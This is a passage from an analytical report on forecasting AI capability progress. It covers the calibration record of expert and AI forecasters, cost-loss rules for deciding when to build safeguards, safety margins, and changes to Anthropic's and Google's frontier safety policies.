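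The questions about OpenAI's risk levels come closest to the capability thresholds in safety policies, and the forecasts for them were worse. On the three questions that could be settled, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of that score comes from the median forecast of 30% for biological and chemical risks. Many respondents doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. According to Epoch AI, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records, mostly on world events) had also drastically underestimated this kind of help.

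Three questions are far too few to show bias. OpenAI also decides for itself when a risk level has risen, so respondents had to predict its judgement as well as its models' capabilities. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the 40% forecast on persuasion can no longer be scored.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's largest test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have since been settled. Four concerned AI results, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

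| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four, which looks like bias. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the results are linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at 1 in 32,000. But the same improvement in language models drove all four. If the results were linked as closely as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the individual probabilities. That would still be a bad miss, but a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes make one like it.

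The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They had underestimated AI progress, and correcting their energy forecasts in the same direction would have made those forecasts worse.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods: assuming no change and continuing the recent trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend either. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

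The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already close to the median forecasts for the end of the year.

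The experts probably erred by assuming that METR's old long-run trend would continue. Their median forecast implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, a doubling time of about seven months, which matches that trend. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between LEAP's experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A typical expert's interval therefore leaves out about half the variance. Including the disagreement would make the interval about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of 2).

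The biggest misses have been in mathematics. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

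Experts have not always underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that, broadly speaking, they had been about right.

### Forecasters who graded themselves

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including several he had made as a member of LEAP. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

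In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and a model reached 53% a year early. The other three outcomes stayed within Todd's intervals: AI revenue, the share of work done with AI help, and the 80% time horizon, for which Todd predicted 6 hours. Five outcomes are too few to say much about the width of the intervals, but both misses were underestimates.

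Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast values between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated every percentage point as equal progress, although a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Both are errors of method that a forecaster can correct.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra then called the forecast much too conservative in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

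Cotra's first forecast now looks better than the second. Faisal reports that recent models have a horizon of about 40 hours (a working week), which is at the top of Cotra's original range. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings. The comparison is rough because the year isn't over and METR has changed its tasks since January. But the original range, which Cotra abandoned after a single model, was not obviously too narrow.

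Cotra also listed ten tasks for 2026, giving AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of five by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of the other five. At those probabilities, AI should manage about four of the first group and one of the second. According to Planned Obsolescence, by 13 August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, both in the 80% group, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It was on track to make a short film, and its progress on a child's birthday party was unclear. In the 20% group, AI was far from being able to plan a wedding but had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of tasks achieved was close to what the stated probabilities imply, though four and a half months remained.

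Cotra did not automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme events, partly because the ten tasks were chosen for being easy to specify. Such tasks are also easier for AI, so fast progress on them is weaker evidence about work that is hard to define.

### When forecasters expected too much

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development by 2027. In February 2026, the group compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025 and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that rate, something the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months.

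Several predictions were too high. The scenario's forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 was 85%, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI reached the predicted $500 billion valuation in October instead of June. Its revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how the group weighted the results. It averaged within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then across categories. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in the group's forecasting model but only 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error. An evaluator therefore needs a copy of the forecast as originally published.

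The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because it started from too high an estimate of the speedup at the time. When the AI Futures Project wrote it, METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group later explained that its estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year. Other forecasts have also started from outdated figures. AI Digest gave respondents a revenue figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and LEAP's 1.5-hour starting point was out of date within three weeks. Checking the starting value takes less work than modelling the growth, and an error in that value carries through the whole forecast.

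By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also forecast their own dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

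| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters share a model and much of their evidence, yet Kokotajlo's 80% interval is just over three years wide and Lifland's is 43 years wide. Their early dates differ by only five months. A company deciding whether to prepare by mid-2027 would therefore get similar advice from all three, but scoring only their medians would leave out most of their disagreement.

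The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This 48% hit rate can't show whether the predictions were well calibrated without the probabilities assigned to them. It would match predictions given a 48% chance each, but would indicate severe overconfidence if each had been given a 90% chance.

### Forecasts made by AI systems

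Companies and officials can now get a forecast from an AI model in minutes. AI models are also easy to test because they can answer a thousand questions, enough to measure coverage well.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models could search a fixed collection of older news articles. No model's intervals contained the correct answer 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. On 1,000 questions, a calibrated model's coverage would typically differ from 90% by only about 1 point by chance.

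If a model's errors follow a bell curve around its central estimates, its coverage shows how much wider its intervals should be. A 90% interval should extend 1.64 standard deviations each way. Gemini's intervals, with 79.1% coverage, extend only 1.26, so they would need to be about 1.3 times as wide. DeepSeek's would need to be about 1.9 times as wide. No single factor would suit every question, because most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000. More reasoning usually helped, raising the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at its medium reasoning setting.

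Newer AI forecasting systems are nearly as accurate as skilled people. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems with ten professionals. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of the best ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its ForecastBench test.

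These contests use questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts earlier claims of parity from backtests on settled questions, because information about the answers can leak into them. The contests measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether newer models still give the narrow intervals that Qin and Andriushchenko found. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that there is less evidence about long-range or unusual questions, and that AI experts have beaten human superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

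Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, no better than a coin toss. When asked for the date of an advance, all six models gave dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and the older GPT-4o by 36 months.

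The late dates are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Every advance in the date test had happened by March 2026, so the test excludes any that a model predicted for 2028 and that will arrive then. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, which also affects lists of AI milestones that surprised experts.

### Correcting a new forecast with old errors

The AI Digest survey has enough numbers for a small recalibration. Four of its benchmarks are scored as percentages, so the table shows the errors in log-odds. A positive error means the outcome was above the forecast.

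| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a similar group forecast that the score on another benchmark would be 60% a year later, with an 80% interval from 50% to 70%.

1. Check for bias. The average error is +0.27 with a standard error of 0.34, so the true bias could easily be zero. Leave the median at 60%.
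2. Measure the spread. The typical error (root mean square) is 0.65.
3. Multiply it by 1.53 to get half the width of an 80% interval, which is 0.99. With a long record the multiplier would be 1.28, but four errors give only a rough idea of the spread.
4. Convert back. A score of 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, so the interval runs from −0.59 to 1.40, or from 36% to 80%.

Also correcting for the average error would move the median to 66%. With the uncertainty in that correction included, the interval would run from 36% to 87%. The low end hardly changes, so the correction matters mainly to someone worried about fast progress.

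Even the wider range, from the method without a shift, can miss the result. It runs from 15% to 56% for Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32%, but the score was 94% with three months still to go. Todd was forecasting slightly more than a year ahead, but that can't explain such a large gap. The main problem is that all four errors come from the same year. If something speeds up progress on every benchmark in one year, it looks like bias in that year's data, and the spread between benchmarks gives no information about how different the next year might be. A forecaster would need errors from many years to measure that, and nobody has them.

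Past forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. The tournament's 2022 forecasts were too low, the 2025 benchmark forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and most of LEAP's forecasts for 2026 were too slow. Forecasters who adjust for the latest error can end up reversing the adjustment. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt lowered an estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. The next year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on the same blog, described an update in the other direction after several models in a row beat expectations.

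The record therefore supports wider intervals more strongly than earlier medians. Shifting the median is justified when the forecaster can identify the cause of the error, such as relying on a seven-month doubling time after the trend had sped up, and the best response is to fix that cause. Adding a general correction as well would count the same error twice. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since then, so adjusting those newer forecasts for Todd's old bias would probably make them predict progress that is too fast.

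Corrections also don't transfer easily between groups. AI Digest's respondents chose to take part, and many already expected rapid progress, so their errors are a poor guide to those of a biologist or a company forecasting its own models. Publishing the original forecast beside the corrected one lets readers judge the change. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, does this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which gives experts' median forecasts and a second set adjusted for their past pessimism. For dangerous AI abilities, AI Digest's survey has only three settled questions about OpenAI's risk levels, too few to estimate such an adjustment.

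## Turning an uncertain forecast into a trigger

Even a company with a well-calibrated range for the threshold date has to decide when to start building its safeguards. People who use weather forecasts face similar decisions, such as whether to grit a road when there is a 20% chance of ice. Meteorologists have analysed these decisions with the cost-loss model since the early twentieth century.

In this model, a precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. Without the precaution, the user loses L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, compares the average expense of the two choices when the event has probability q:

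- with the precaution, C;
- without it, q × L.

The user should act whenever the probability q exceeds C/L, the ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss it would prevent, because acting then lowers the expected total of cost and loss. L includes only preventable loss, so if safeguards would stop only half of the harm, L halves and the ratio doubles.

Real ratios tend to be low. Richardson cites estimates of 2% to 5% for orchard owners, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. People with low ratios should expect many false alarms. If an orchard owner takes precautions whenever the chance of damage is 5%, 19 out of 20 precautions will be unnecessary, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

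### What a bad forecast costs

Suppose that safeguards would cost a company €10 million and would prevent a loss of €200 million if its model crossed the capability threshold. The company should build them if the probability of a crossing is above 5%, because €10 million is 5% of €200 million.

A forecaster gives a 2% chance of a crossing, so the company doesn't build the safeguards. But events this forecaster rates at 2% happen 10% of the time, so the company's expected loss is €20 million, when the safeguards would have cost €10 million. Over 50 such decisions, it would lose about €1 billion from five crossings, whereas ignoring the forecaster and always building the safeguards would have cost €500 million.

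An error of the same size is harmless if the forecaster gives 12% and the true rate is 20%, because the company builds the safeguards either way. If the forecaster instead overestimates, giving 10% when the true rate is 2%, the company spends €10 million to avoid an expected loss of €4 million, so the error costs €6 million per decision.

Richardson's remedy is to recalibrate forecasts against past outcomes, so if events forecast at 2% happened 10% of the time, users should treat a new 2% forecast as 10%. AI forecasters rarely have a long enough record for this, but a company can at least check whether its decision would change across the range of plausible probabilities.

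A yes-or-no forecast is useful to fewer people than a probability. Richardson examined five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The yes-or-no version provided up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast to users with ratios of about 30%, but no benefit to those with ratios below 20% or above 60%. The probability version helped a much wider range of users. A company that sends a regulator only a single date creates the same problem, because the regulator may have a very different ratio from the company's.

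The ratio also depends on who bears the loss. If only €20 million of the €200 million would fall on the company, its ratio is 50%, and it has a financial reason to wait until a crossing is more likely than not. A regulator concerned with the whole loss would want the company to act at 5%. The regulator should therefore set the probability that triggers action, or make the company liable for more of the damage.

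Richardson points out that the model assumes losses can be expressed as numbers and that users care only about their average expense over many decisions. A catastrophe may happen only once, so nobody can average it out. Someone who would accept a higher average expense to avoid the worst outcome should act at a lower probability than the ratio gives.

### Comparing triggers

A rule's trigger can be a probability or a percentile. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows that the two are equivalent. Acting when the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds 5% is the same as acting when the 95th percentile of forecast ability reaches the threshold. Acting when the median reaches it makes sense only if the safeguards cost half as much as the loss they prevent.

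In the earlier simulation, which started from an 8-hour time horizon, the chance of a model crossing the 167-hour threshold was about 2% by month 12, 22% by month 18 and 50% by month 23. Suppose safeguards take six months to build, the company reviews its tests every six months and, for simplicity, the forecast doesn't change.

| Trigger | Work starts | Chance that a model crosses before the safeguards are ready |
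|---|---|---|
| Six months before the median date | Month 17 | 50% |
| The chance of a crossing before the next test exceeds 5% (or the 95th percentile of ability at the next test is above the threshold) | Month 12 | 22% |
| The chance of a crossing within 12 months exceeds 5% | Month 6 | 2% |
| A model's measured ability comes within a fixed safety margin of the threshold | Depends on the margin | Depends on the margin |

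The second and third triggers use the same 5% cutoff, but the second covers only the period before the next test. At month 6, the forecast chance of a crossing by month 12 is 2%, so the company waits. By the next test, it is too late to have safeguards ready before month 18. The forecast has to cover the time until the next decision plus the time it takes to build the safeguards.

Using an early percentile can also reduce disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, gave similar early dates for an automated coder. However, early percentiles are hard to check against past results and depend heavily on how the forecaster combined the layers of uncertainty.

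### How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin triggers action when a model's measured ability is still some distance below the threshold. If ability grows exponentially,

margin = measurement error × 2^(months between tests / doubling time in months)

If time horizons double every three months and tests are six months apart, a horizon can grow fourfold between tests. If a test may also underestimate a model's horizon by a factor of two, the margin has to be eightfold. For the 167-hour threshold, the company would have to act once a model's measured horizon reached 21 hours. The best models already exceed that, with horizons of about a working week.

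The eightfold margin is enough only if the company stops development when a model reaches the trigger. If the company won't promise to pause and continues development during the six months it spends building safeguards, ability can grow 16-fold in the 12 months after the last test below the trigger. With measurement error included, the company needs a 32-fold margin, so it has to act at about 5 hours.

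The result is also sensitive to the doubling time. If it falls to two months, ability grows eightfold between tests, and even a company that pauses needs a 16-fold margin.

Multiplying the worst growth by the worst measurement error can exaggerate the risk, because the two are unlikely to happen together. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe a way to choose the size of a precaution when costs rise in proportion to that size. If each extra doubling of margin costs €1 million and each doubling of shortfall causes a €20 million loss, the best margin is large enough 95% of the time. Suppose ability grows by an average of two doublings between tests, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and there is a 5% chance that the test underestimates ability by more than a factor of two. If both errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the company needs a margin of 3.3 doublings, or about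 tenfold.

### Anthropic's scaling buffer

Anthropic included a margin of this kind in its first policy, in September 2023. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It aimed to set the tests' warning level so that a model at that level would need six times as much effective compute to reach the level Anthropic considered dangerous. A model just under the warning level at one test could therefore gain a fourfold increase in effective compute before the next and still be 1.5-fold below the dangerous level. That 1.5-fold margin had to cover both measurement error and any training that continued during the tests, so a twofold measurement error would have exceeded it.

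The buffer also depended on Anthropic's promise to stop training a model if it reached the warning level before the next set of safeguards was ready. Before each training run, the company would also forecast the model's abilities, including how likely it was to need the next level of safeguards. These internal forecasts were to inform executives and the board, and were "not hard commitments".

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It acknowledged that it had relied on rough predictions in one area because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had also completed its latest tests three days late, and some of them had left out basic elicitation techniques. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure and extended the time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work.

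Waiting longer between tests may be worthwhile if it makes the tests better, but it also requires a larger margin. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. Anthropic removed its numerical margin when it lengthened the wait.

Anthropic replaced the number with a burden of proof. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, it had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. The company also hoped to improve its testers' informal forecasts until it could rely on them. If a model was only just below the threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could require the next test before the usual fourfold increase.

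A requirement that applies when a company cannot rule out a danger is in effect triggered at a low probability, but it doesn't specify that probability. Two people can agree that there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold and still disagree about whether they have ruled it out. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

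Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause. The current version sets no numerical buffer, and in it Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead, and it explains its own reasoning in regular risk reports.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the earlier versions' alert thresholds and the buffer between them and the critical levels, but does not give the buffer's size. If progress makes the buffer too small, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It may also move the threshold after a model reaches it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version 10% for the frequency of its evaluations,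 partly because that version did not define the buffer.

### Whether forecasts should bind anyone

Some people conclude from this history that forecasts are too weak a basis for binding a company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing safety measures mainly on capabilities that models have demonstrated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates how wide the uncertainty is. If algorithms improve as fast as the highest current estimates suggest, developers could need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030 to reach the same capabilities. A buffer measured in raw compute would then soon be far too small.

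Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, makes a broader case against strict commitments in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a company that predicts the future badly can bind itself to measures that do little for safety. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because finding otherwise would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself.

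This is a serious problem, but replacing forecasts with tests does not solve it. The pressure Karnofsky describes came from a rule about what existing models can do. If a trigger would be very expensive for a company, the company has a reason to interpret the evidence favourably, whether that evidence is a forecast, a test score or a safety argument.

The main argument for binding forecasts is that observation comes too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that by the time a company notices a jump in capability, it may be too large for the company's safeguards. Some protections also take years to build. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from theft by state-backed attackers within two years without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree. Yet Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models needing such protection would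 arrive in that time. A rule that applied only after a positive test would leave those models exposed.

In their analysis for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund think that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they prefer honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep.

A third position is that weak forecasts justify cheap, reversible steps but not expensive ones. The cost-loss rule mostly supports this, because a cheap step needs only a small probability to justify it, and reversibility limits the harm from a mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* goes further for slow investments such as research programmes, recommending that they continue whatever the forecast. But an expensive step can also have a low cost-loss ratio if the potential loss is large enough.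 Forecasts should therefore be binding for preparation, which has to begin early, while the most expensive steps should also require evidence from the model itself.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The table applies this to a company whose safeguards take two months to design and four to build. Each month that a dangerous capability exists without these safeguards causes an average loss of €50 million, and confirming a test result takes two months. All amounts are illustrative.

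| Step | Cost | Loss prevented | Act above | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the safeguards and test more often | €1 million | €100 million | 1% | A forecast with reasons |
| Build the safeguards but leave them off | €10 million | €200 million | 5% | A forecast from a backtested method, or a test score within the safety margin |
| Switch them on before confirming the result | €30 million | €100 million | 30% | A test score within the margin, and no convincing argument that the model is below the threshold |
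| Stop training until the model is secure | €500 million | €10 billion (theft of the model) | 5% | The same, plus a quick outside review |

The first two steps depend on the probability that some model will cross the threshold before the company could finish the work if it waited until the next review to start. The last two depend on the probability that the company's current model has already crossed it.

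Stopping training costs 50 times as much as building safeguards but has the same 5% ratio, so both require the same probability of a crossing. How much to spend on checking that probability depends on the amount at stake. A €1 million review is small compared with a €500 million mistake, but it would add a tenth to the cost of building the safeguards. The review also has to be quick, because the model could be stolen while the company waits.

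Several small steps should also reduce the pressure that Karnofsky describes, because admitting that a model is close to a threshold would no longer lead straight to a pause. Each step also needs a condition for reversing it, or the company may keep a precaution in place after the evidence has changed.

One possible false alarm on which to test these rules came in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that its model posed little risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. The protections took work from many parts of the company and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. They also made the model much harder to misuse, though Karnofsky is unsure whether this justified the effort.

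Under the rules in the table, Anthropic would have designed and built the protections either way, since that required only a 5% chance that the model had crossed the threshold. It would have switched them on immediately only if it put that chance above 30%. At a lower probability, it would have waited for more evidence and avoided most of the disruption. Without a stated probability, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules called for acting immediately or waiting. At 30%, seven in ten decisions to switch the protections on would turn out to be unnecessary, so one false alarm would not show that the rule was wrong.

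In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, in December 2026, but a model did so early in 2026. Suppose a company had tied its safeguards to that score and reviewed the forecast every six months.

- If it had started six months before the central estimate, it would have begun in June 2026 and finished in December, about ten months late.
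- If it had started when the chance of a crossing within 12 months exceeded 5%, it would have waited in February 2025 and begun in August. By then, a curve fitted to the published dates gives about a 20% chance of a crossing by August 2026. The safeguards would have been ready in February 2026, within weeks of the crossing.

The early trigger would almost have made up for a forecast that was ten months too late. The company could have gained more time by updating the forecast after each model release, since scores were already well above it by the end of 2025.

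## A test case: has AI progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell from noisy data whether a threshold has been met. The company considers this one met if its models could replace all of its research staff, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. In April, June, August and September 2026, Anthropic concluded that neither condition had been met. In November it told investors that it judged the threshold met, because of what it expects from future models. Enough of the evidence is public to check the speed condition step by step.

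### What the rule asks

Anthropic's current wording, which dates from 8 July 2026, combines measurements, forecasts and counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened without AI's help) in one condition.

| Part of the condition | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Anthropic observes double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities | Measurement |
| Or it expects to | Forecast |
| The rate is double what Anthropic would expect | Forecast or counterfactual, depending on the reading |
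| The rate is also double the fastest extended rate seen without significant AI contributions | Measurement, once someone decides when AI's contributions became significant |
| Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling | Counterfactual |
| If the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further | Forecast |

Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, but this requirement applies only to the baseline. Anthropic sets no minimum length for the doubled rate, so a single exceptional model might be enough.

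Anthropic reworded the threshold on 2 April, five days before it published its first measurement, and again on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for its August Risk Report. In July, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI, because a steady trend may continue. In September, Anthropic described something close to this case. It said its own use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", with no clear sign of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. The July wording may therefore have mattered more to the August decision than any measurement did.

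### Putting models and tests on one scale

Measuring "aggregate capabilities" requires a way to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a test is

score = σ(a(C − D))

Here σ is the same S-curve as in Apollo's backtest, C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A program finds the values that best fit all known scores at once. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

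Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a = 0.15. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 82% and one at 176 scores 98%. Near the top, small differences in score imply large differences in ability. Going from 50% to 52% raises the estimated ability by about half a point, while going from 96% to 98% raises it by nearly five, and a couple of faulty questions could produce that change.

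The noise in a score also matters more when the score is near 100%. A test's information about a model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's score. About 13 tests on which a model scores 98% provide as much information as one equally long test on which it scores 50%. Once a model scores near 100% on most of the available tests, adding more easy ones barely helps.

Anthropic had this problem in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for the new model. Few benchmarks and models link the internal and public data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

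The published intervals are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the middle 95% of the results. For an estimate that behaves like an average, dropping a random fifth of the data produces half the spread of an ordinary bootstrap. The intervals would need to be about twice as wide to reflect the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

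### The slope ratio

Anthropic plotted the AECI scores of its best models against time, chose a breakpoint and fitted a straight line to each side. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 would mean that progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview. It reports ratios between 1.86 and 4.3 in the April system card. Changing only the breakpoint can therefore change whether the measured rate had doubled.

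The comparison doesn't quite match the policy. The earlier line gives an average rate, but the policy's current wording refers to the fastest rate sustained over an extended period. The policy also illustrates doubling with "effective scaleup", which combines compute and algorithmic efficiency. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. A doubled AECI slope is equivalent to this only if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective scaleup.

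To see how uncertain the ratio is, suppose a company releases a frontier model every two months, each 3 points better than the last. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what the AECI's published intervals imply. One line is fitted to ten early models and another to the most recent few. The table gives the range that would contain 95% of the ratios if the series were simulated many times.

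| Models on the later line | Ratio if speed has not changed | Ratio if speed has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.9 to 2.9 | 0.2 to 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

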